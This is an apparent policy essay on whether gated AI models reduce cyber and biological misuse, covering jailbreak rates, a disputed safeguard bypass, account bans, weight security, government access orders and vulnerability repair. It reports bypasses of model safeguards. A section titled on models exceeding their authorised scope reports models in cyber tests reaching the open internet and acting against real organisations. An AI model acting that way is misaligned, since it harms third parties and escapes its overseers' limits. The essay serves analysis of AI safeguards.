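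Even so, the best-guarded closed models resist bypass much better than the leading open ones. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, and the same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. SaferAI, which doesn't sell a model, found a similar contrast between the previous generation of GLM and Claude models. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

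An open developer could instead try to protect the public by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The model would then lack the dangerous knowledge, so protection wouldn't depend on refusals that users could remove. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well on open protein models and largely preserved their other abilities, but that further training might undo it. The approach seems less promising for exploit-building, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming.

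### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic has made a stronger claim for Fable 5 than AISI's results would suggest. According to its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic's own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find one eventually. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive, keep any others narrow, and use monitoring to shut down attacks that succeed.

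Thousands of hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak is good evidence that such jailbreaks are rare, but a popular model will get far more hours of attention from attackers. Suppose the testing took 3,000 hours and universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate. If the rate were one per 1,000 hours, the chance of finding none would be e^−3, or about 5 per cent, so the rate is probably lower. It could easily be one per 5,000 hours, which would give a 55 per cent chance of finding none. At that rate, attackers who spent 100,000 hours on the model would find about 20.

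David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a very different account. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Semafor's source identified the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, provide an exploit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

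Anthropic agreed that the technique worked but called it narrow. Every other model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic described the behaviour as routine defensive work that Fable 5's filters block only as a precaution. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic then trained a new classifier to stop the technique, and that the government withdrew an order that had forced Fable 5 offline.

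These accounts show that a bypass existed, but not that it was universal. Anthropic has the stronger argument on marginal risk, because an exploit that much weaker models can also write adds almost nothing to what attackers already have. But its comparison with those models covers only what Amazon's researchers demonstrated, and a determined attacker might have taken the same technique further. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, when it had a strong reason to want its model back on sale.

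A request to find the flaws in a program reads the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. A filter strict enough to stop the attacker will also stop the owner, so a public gate for cyber skills will always have borderline cases.

### How resistant is resistant enough?

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model and the gate stops 99 per cent of them, so ten succeed. If they are fraudsters who each steal $5,000, victims lose $50,000 when they might have lost $5 million. Most people would call that a good gate, especially since banks can refund some of the money and the police can pursue some of the thieves.

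Now suppose that all 1,000 want to make a pandemic agent, and that each person who gets the model's help has a 1 in 10 chance of starting an epidemic. If the gate again stops all but ten of them, the chance of at least one epidemic is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. To bring that chance down to 1 per cent, the gate would have to stop about 99.99 per cent of attempts.

The 1 in 10 figure is invented, and the laboratory trial in which novices gained nothing measurable from AI suggests that it is far too high for models of that generation. If each success had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic, the same 99 per cent gate would cut the risk of an epidemic from about 63 per cent to 1 per cent. How strong the gate needs to be therefore depends on the obstacles that remain after someone gets past it, such as difficult laboratory work and the screening of DNA orders.

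Even the gate that leaves a 65 per cent chance of an epidemic is better than open release, which would make one almost certain. But the developer could also offer the dangerous knowledge only to vetted laboratories, or to nobody. The share of misuse that a gate stops is a fair measure of its quality for common crime, but when a catastrophe is possible, the developer also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

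#### Persistence and bans

If a filter misses 1 per cent of harmful requests, someone who sends 200 different ones has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one answer, assuming each request's outcome is independent of the others.

Bans make a large difference here. Let p be the chance that a harmful request gets through, and d the chance that a blocked request leads to a ban. The attacker either succeeds at once, with chance p, or survives a blocked request and is back where he started. His chance of success before a ban is therefore

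P = p / (p + d·(1 − p))

With p at 1 per cent and d at 10 per cent, P is about 9 per cent, so he would need about 11 accounts on average to get one answer. If half of blocked requests led to a ban, he would need about 50.

Banning accounts only helps if new ones are hard to get. Thousands of fraudulent accounts were allegedly used to distil Claude, which suggests that a well-funded organisation can get plenty. Stricter identity checks would make banned accounts harder to replace, even on a service that stays open to the public.

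One answer is rarely enough to carry out an attack. This also favours the defender, because each further request is another chance to catch the user. A universal jailbreak removes most of that advantage because it works repeatedly until the developer notices and fixes it. If its discoverer publishes it, people who could never have found it themselves can use it too. How quickly the developer fixes it can then matter as much as how many hours it took to find.

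#### What this means for the choice to close

In the worked example in the second section, closing the model reduced harm as long as less than about 59 per cent of the misuse got past the gate. Suppose opportunists would cause 70 per cent of the harm under open release, and the gate stops all but 5 per cent of that. Skilled criminals would cause the other 30 per cent, and the gate stops none of it. The share that gets through is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3, or about 34 per cent, and closing is clearly worthwhile. If skilled criminals would instead cause 80 per cent of the harm, the share is 81 per cent and closing does more harm than good.

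The best current gates probably pass this test for crimes that need many unskilled people. They may be much less effective against a small group of professionals, though such a group may also need the model less.

### Keeping thieves away from the weights

A thief who copies the weights never has to deal with the filters, the monitoring or the bans. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published a report for RAND on how to prevent this, with five security levels that are still the usual yardstick. Each level describes the strongest attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

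| Security level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading states' hacking agencies, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those agencies, in their top-priority operations |

The RAND report lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Defences have to cover all 38 because a thief needs only one to succeed.

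Developers say little in public about which security level they meet. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, offered his own guess that most leading laboratories had roughly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Anthropic has been more specific than most about which attackers it expects to stop. When it tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the measures were aimed at sophisticated attackers outside governments, but not at sophisticated insiders or the most capable states.

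The highest level of security seems some way off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers with a state's infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. Its standard for data centres was still in its first revision in May 2026, and even a developer that met it could only "plausibly" stop such attackers.

If these estimates are roughly right, closing a model keeps its weights from ordinary criminals but perhaps not from a major state that badly wants them. A state that stole the weights would have a reason to keep them secret, since publishing them would arm its enemies too. If it did, everyone else would still face the gate. But thieves sometimes publish what they steal, as the Shadow Brokers did with the NSA's exploit, which criminals were using within weeks.

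A developer's methods are harder to guard than its model weights. RAND pointed out in July 2026 that the weights can sit on a few secured servers, while knowledge of how to train the model is spread through code, documents and people's heads. That knowledge can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. RAND thinks practical precautions would still reduce the risk substantially, and that most leading developers might already be taking the simpler ones.

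### Models that exceed their authorised scope

A gate against outsiders does not prevent harm that begins inside the developer's own tests. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cyber evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the latest as the fourth case of a model accessing outside systems without authorisation. AISI also had an incident, in which agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. No outsider bypassed a gate in these cases, so even perfect vetting of users would not have prevented them.

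## Can the rules of access survive political and commercial pressure?

Access controls can keep out every attacker and still fail if someone with power over the developer changes the rules. A customer, an owner or a government can press for wider access. A government can also order the developer to cut off everyone's access, or decide for itself who gets it. Anthropic faced all of these pressures in the first half of 2026.

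Wider access allows more misuse, and at the extreme it amounts to open release. Shutting the gate stops misuse, but it also stops people from using the model to fix things. In the worked example in the second section, the gate already prevents 8 of the 10 units of misuse a month, so shutting it prevents only 2 more. That is worthwhile only if the extra loss to legitimate users is smaller than 2 units a month. A takeover is harder to judge, because its effect depends on what the new controller wants.

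### The shutdown of June 2026

The US government forced Anthropic's gate shut three days after the company released two new models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign national can use either model, and Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
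| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of approved organisations, which can have Mythos 5 back |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent the order as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The order covered every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and had no way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore turned the models off for Americans too, which the order hadn't required.

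Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The trigger was the bypass Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5's safeguards. The administration also claimed that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the bypass, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reports. He said other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't have to.

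In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the threat and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have similar narrow gaps, so recalling a model over one of them would stop almost all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent, statutory process. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

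If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results, the suspension kept very little from foreign spies. The government may have had secret evidence of something worse, such as the suspected Chinese access to Mythos. But Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic added a better filter to Fable 5 and promised closer cooperation, and a better filter would not have solved that problem.

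The order also hurt defenders. Taken literally, it barred foreign staff at Britain's AISI, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

The order's legal basis was new. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown, a law firm, points out that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Commerce had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the code or technology. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think Commerce doesn't already have that power. A customer with employees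 in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### The government's say over who gets access

The first step of the reversal gave the government direct control of the access list. Lutnick's letter of 26 June named the organisations that could use Mythos 5 without a licence, and he kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios reports. For four days he, not Anthropic, decided who could use the company's most dangerous model. Anthropic said that the approved organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure, a sensible choice if the aim is safety. An official with other aims could use the same power to reward political friends.

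Lutnick lifted the remaining controls in return for commitments from Anthropic. The company agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW. Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter doesn't define either condition and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

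OpenAI came under similar pressure before it released GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked it to limit the launch, the first time the government had made such a request in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI offered the model to around 20 companies, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others. The general release followed in July.

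Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that some people suspected the administration had singled out Anthropic because of the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. The limits on GPT-5.6 weaken that suspicion, because OpenAI had no such quarrel.

OpenAI described its own limits as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), but it had little freedom to refuse them after a competitor had just lost its best product for two weeks. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process in which developers share models with the government up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow that process.

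### The Pentagon and the "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about limits on the government's own use of Claude. The company held a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use", but Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain.

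Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them for Pentagon work, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. News Anyway reports that the government had never before publicly given an American company this label.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California on 27 August. The statute in that case applies only when an adversary engages in sabotage or subversion, and the judge ruled that enforcing contract terms in good faith was neither. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

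On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

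The Pentagon has a serious argument. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court thought it reasonable to fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. That fear is a good reason for an army to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in work where such a refusal couldn't matter.

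On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, writing two days later, expected the court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not yet decided, so the label remained in force.

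Most gates include refusals, so the appeals court's reasoning could apply to any developer that sells to the government. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could use the statute against American suppliers whose restrictions interfere with government operations. But the statute governs what the government buys and doesn't let Hegseth order Anthropic to retrain Claude. Anthropic kept its limits and lost business as a result. A developer that depended more on federal contracts might have given in.

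Together, the two disputes come uncomfortably close to a captured gate. The government wanted fewer limits on its own use and, for a time, required others to get its permission. The demands came from different departments with different complaints, so they aren't good evidence of a plan. But a government that wanted to capture a gate could use the same legal powers.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

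Commercial pressure is harder to observe, because a company can widen access without being ordered to. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, 63 days later. This didn't break its word, since it had ruled out general release only for Mythos Preview itself, but anyone who had taken the restriction to cover all models of that class would have been wrong.

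Anthropic attributes the change to better safeguards. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It also gave Fable 5's filters their wide safety margin. It did not claim that the underlying capability had become less dangerous, and it still described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

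In April, Anthropic had said that restricted access would give organisations time to strengthen their defences. In June, it relied on the filters instead and didn't claim that those organisations had finished. Its reason for thinking the public was safe had therefore changed, and the new reason is valid only as long as the filters work.

Anthropic had a financial motive to release Fable 5 quickly. It confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing on 1 June, eight days before the launch, according to News Anyway. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was racing OpenAI to go public, according to Fortune (2026). But there was also a reasonable safety argument for the release. OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5 to the public since April, so a filtered Fable 5 added less risk in June than it would have two months earlier. A competitor's product reduces both the marginal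 risk of a release and the profit from waiting, so it is almost impossible to infer a developer's motives from the timing.

Many users complained that Fable 5's filters were too strict, while the administration thought they were too easy to bypass. Public pressure in June led Anthropic to tighten them. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests.

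Commercial pressure is more likely to work slowly in the other direction, toward wider access. A company that vets its users has to admit new ones, which partners and journalists may notice, while a company that relies on filters can just adjust a threshold. Customers are pleased each time the company loosens the filter, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the filter has improved or the company has accepted more risk.

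Political pressure can also reach a company through its investors. Fortune points out that hostility from the administration, or the risk that it might turn off Anthropic's models again, could hinder Anthropic's listing. A company about to sell shares has more reason to accept a government's terms, whether or not they improve safety.

### Open rivals and foreign governments

Other people's decisions can also make a developer's access rules pointless. After Kimi K3 nearly matched American models in July, the Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese developers it accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

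The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 original signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Palantir, the security company CrowdStrike and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" and argued that openness also helps defenders.

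Many signatories had an interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Hugging Face distributes the models. Google and OpenAI, which offer most of their best models only as services, signed after first abstaining. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that refused to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. White House adviser David Sacks and others accused the company of using safety to protect its business.

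Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban. He conceded that a ban would protect the company from competition, but said it would do little for security because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked instead for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

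He seems right about the ban. It would bind companies that obey American law, but criminals could still download the same weights from a site abroad. So it would not restore anyone's monopoly, and American security teams would lose the models. A ban might make open release less profitable for Chinese developers and so discourage later releases, but this would take time and might not work.

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had not banned these models or put their developers on its export blacklist over distillation. Zhou describes a narrower response that combines limits on government purchases, technical defences against distillation, and support for American open models.

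#### The chip rule of November

The government's next big step was a Commerce Department rule, issued on 16 November, that requires American suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly the power of 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*. The rule also requires licences for sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It may delay future Chinese models but doesn't affect those already published.

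The Commerce Department said in early 2025 that it would not enforce an earlier rule on chip exports and would replace it. The replacement took until November 2026, and in the meantime billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back some restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). A developer that relies on chip controls to protect its lead therefore also depends on relations between Washington and Beijing.

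#### Allies and China

Allied governments have their own reason to distrust American control of access. The June order weakened allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios, and the first exemption restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for its international partners. A government that can lose a tool at 90 minutes' notice might sensibly prefer an open model that is a few months behind, because nobody can take it away. Nationality rules meant to keep a capability from China could therefore increase allies' demand for Chinese models.

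The strongest open models come from China, so a Chinese rule against publishing dangerous weights would extend closed models' lead far more than an American ban on using those weights. Beijing has some reason to want such a rule, since criminals can use GLM-5.3 against Chinese networks too. But open models win Chinese companies users abroad, and a general agreement to keep dangerous models closed would favour the country with the best closed models.

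### What would make the rules last longer

In the worked example, the access rules had a 3 per cent chance of failing each month, which gives them about an 86 per cent chance of lasting the five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. That might be good enough for one model, but each new model restarts the lead at a higher level, so the rules have to keep holding. Their chance of lasting three years without a failure is only about a third.

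#### Statute

A law could set out who may restrict a model, on what grounds and for how long. Anthropic has proposed that a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration screen advanced models before release. The regulator would at least apply the same rules to every company, whereas Lutnick's letters applied to a single company.

A statute protects the rules of access only if its wording is narrow. Lutnick and Hegseth both claimed to act under existing statutes. The two courts in the Pentagon case reached opposite results on the same conduct, largely because one statute requires an adversary and the other, as the majority read it, doesn't even require a bad motive. A new law that let officials block any model they considered a security risk would leave developers about as exposed as they were in June.

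#### Independent review

Courts can correct abuses, but slowly. The appeals court ruled on the supply chain label almost seven months after Hegseth imposed it, which is longer than Anthropic's lead over open models in exploit-building. The June order lasted 18 days, too short for most lawsuits to reach a ruling. An independent panel that had to confirm or cancel an emergency order within, say, ten days would protect developers and their users better than courts do. It could also hear complaints from organisations that a developer had refused access.

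The panel would need a standard to apply. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could get it. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first point, by Anthropic's tests. The companies have an interest in a scale that rates their failures as minor, so someone else should do the scoring. CAISI could be a candidate because it tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes, though it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

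Regular tests of this kind would also help against commercial pressure. If an outside body measured how much misuse a filter let through before and after each change, a company could not quietly accept more risk to win customers.

The White House accord of 29 September goes a small way towards this. Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor might notice a company weakening its rules of access. But the accord is voluntary, so a company under enough commercial pressure can abandon it. It also does not stop the government from sending another letter like the one in June.

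#### Agreement between states

Only an agreement with China could deal with Chinese open releases. It would be easier to verify than most arms control agreements, with little need for inspections, because everyone can see when a developer publishes weights. But it would have to deter even the first violation, since nobody can reverse an open release.

The United States and China are a long way from such an agreement. After a summit in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Both could reduce misunderstandings, but neither commits anyone to keep a model closed. On 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet again, China's foreign ministry said the new chip rule violated understandings between the two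 countries and promised to defend China's interests.

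## What does a head start buy defenders?

A head start gives defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers have an equally good tool. During theirs, Anthropic's partners found software flaws much faster than anyone could fix them, and most were probably still unfixed when GLM-5.3 came out. In biology, where some defences take years to build, a head start of a few months would achieve less.

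### Why a temporary lead can be worth having

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues for using such a lead. She starts from the fact that any fixed level of AI ability gets cheaper to reach over time. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way. Inspectors would at first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She thinks permanent controls on a fixed AI capability would become more invasive and less effective for the same reason.

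Toner calls the gap between the best models and freely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. AISI uses the term "preparation time" more narrowly, for the months when defenders who can use the best closed models act before others get the same abilities without safeguards. Toner also includes preparation that needs no AI, such as teaching power grid operators about coming threats or planning how an economy would recover from a major attack.

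Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recommend similar work in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. They argue that limiting its spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

A temporary monopoly can still be useful, because the repairs made during it outlast it. If a programmer fixes a flaw in May, it is still fixed in September, when attackers can download the model. The term D in the formula from the second section represents this benefit. In the worked example there, D was zero and open release caused 10 units of misuse a month. If repairs made during the lead prevented a fifth of that harm for the following year, D would be 24 units, more than the 18.1 units that closing the model gained in other ways. The benefit would not last forever, since defenders would eventually have made some of those repairs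 anyway.

Defenders can lengthen the buffer by starting before the dangerous model exists, but this requires good forecasts. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, and that one open model was enough to end the head start in exploit-building.

Toner admits that her strategy could fail. Several new threats might arrive at once, someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models that are already public better at hacking, or the operators of critical infrastructure might need more time than the buffer provides.

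### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

The launch partners of Project Glasswing included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Cisco and JPMorganChase (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*). The organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and added the power, water and healthcare sectors. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on that organisation could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners with such wide reach makes sense when access is scarce, because a fix in widely used software can protect everyone who runs it.

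By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

The later totals are much larger. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found 5,500 more in open-source software by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of these were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partners' data came from only 33 organisations and developers had released just over 9,300 patches. If each patch fixed one flaw, about 7 per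 cent of the total had been fixed. Even if every patch fixed a serious flaw, about 72 per cent of the serious flaws remained.

Anthropic publishes more detail about its own search of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the figures for reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November:

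| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Most possible flaws never reached a maintainer, because people first had to reproduce them, judge how serious they were and write a report. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. Some maintainers also asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

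Outsiders doubt some of the figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in May that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck compared Anthropic's dashboard with its public ledger of individual flaws. In September the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but he could find only 202 in the ledger (Garrity, 2026, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By November the dashboard total was 629 and the ledger total was 217. Anthropic withholds details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, which might account for part of the gap.

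The severity ratings also look too high. Of the flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that severe. If the partners relied on Claude's ratings and those were equally inflated, the May count of 10,000 serious flaws would fall to about 5,600, which is still a large number to find in a few weeks.

The false alarm rate depends on who checks the findings. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of those they reviewed. But the maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Those reports came from a newer scanning service that leaves the checking to maintainers, so both figures can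 be right. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has reasons to question a rival source, but curl's maintainers are better judges of curl than either company.

### How much repair fits into five months

Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every H months. After t months they have fixed a share of

1 − 2^(−t/H)

Glasswing's first partners had a little under five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and the organisations that joined in June had less than three. The table shows what defenders working at three different speeds could fix in those periods and in a full year.

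| Time to fix half the remaining flaws | 3 months of lead | 5 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 69% | 94% |
| 8.5 months | 22% | 33% | 62% |
| 12 months | 16% | 25% | 50% |

In a five-month lead, defenders would fix most of the flaws at the fastest of these speeds, but only a quarter at the slowest. A very short delay achieves little at any of these speeds. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai spent its two-week delay on safety evaluation with vetted security partners. If those partners had spent the time fixing flaws instead, they would have fixed about 10 per cent at the fastest speed and 3 per cent at the slowest.

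The middle row is a rough estimate from Anthropic's open-source figures. On 22 May, 1,499 reported flaws had no known patch. Over the next 5.4 months the number of patches rose by 532. Even if all 532 had gone to the flaws waiting in May, about 65 per cent of the backlog would have remained, which corresponds to a half-time of 8.5 months. Some patches must have gone to newer reports, so the May backlog probably shrank more slowly. On the other hand, some reports were false alarms that needed no patch, and Anthropic thinks it misses fixes that maintainers release without an announcement, both of which make repair look slower than it was.

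Anthropic also reported in May that a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only finished repairs, and the quick ones are finished first. Maintainers had patched just 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported to them by then, so the average is a poor guide to how long the other 455 will take.

Repair speed depends heavily on who does the work. Businesses using Claude Security, a scanning product based on a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually need volunteers and a careful exchange of reports. Mozilla also used its own staff to repair its browser. The five-month lead may therefore have been long enough for well-staffed companies but far too short for the volunteer projects they rely on.

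### From a fix to a protected system

A patch protects only the people who install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a maintainer releases the fix, but cautions that users may not have installed it. If developers fix 69 per cent of the flaws in a product and 70 per cent of its users install each fix in time, patches protect, on average, about 48 per cent of users from a given flaw.

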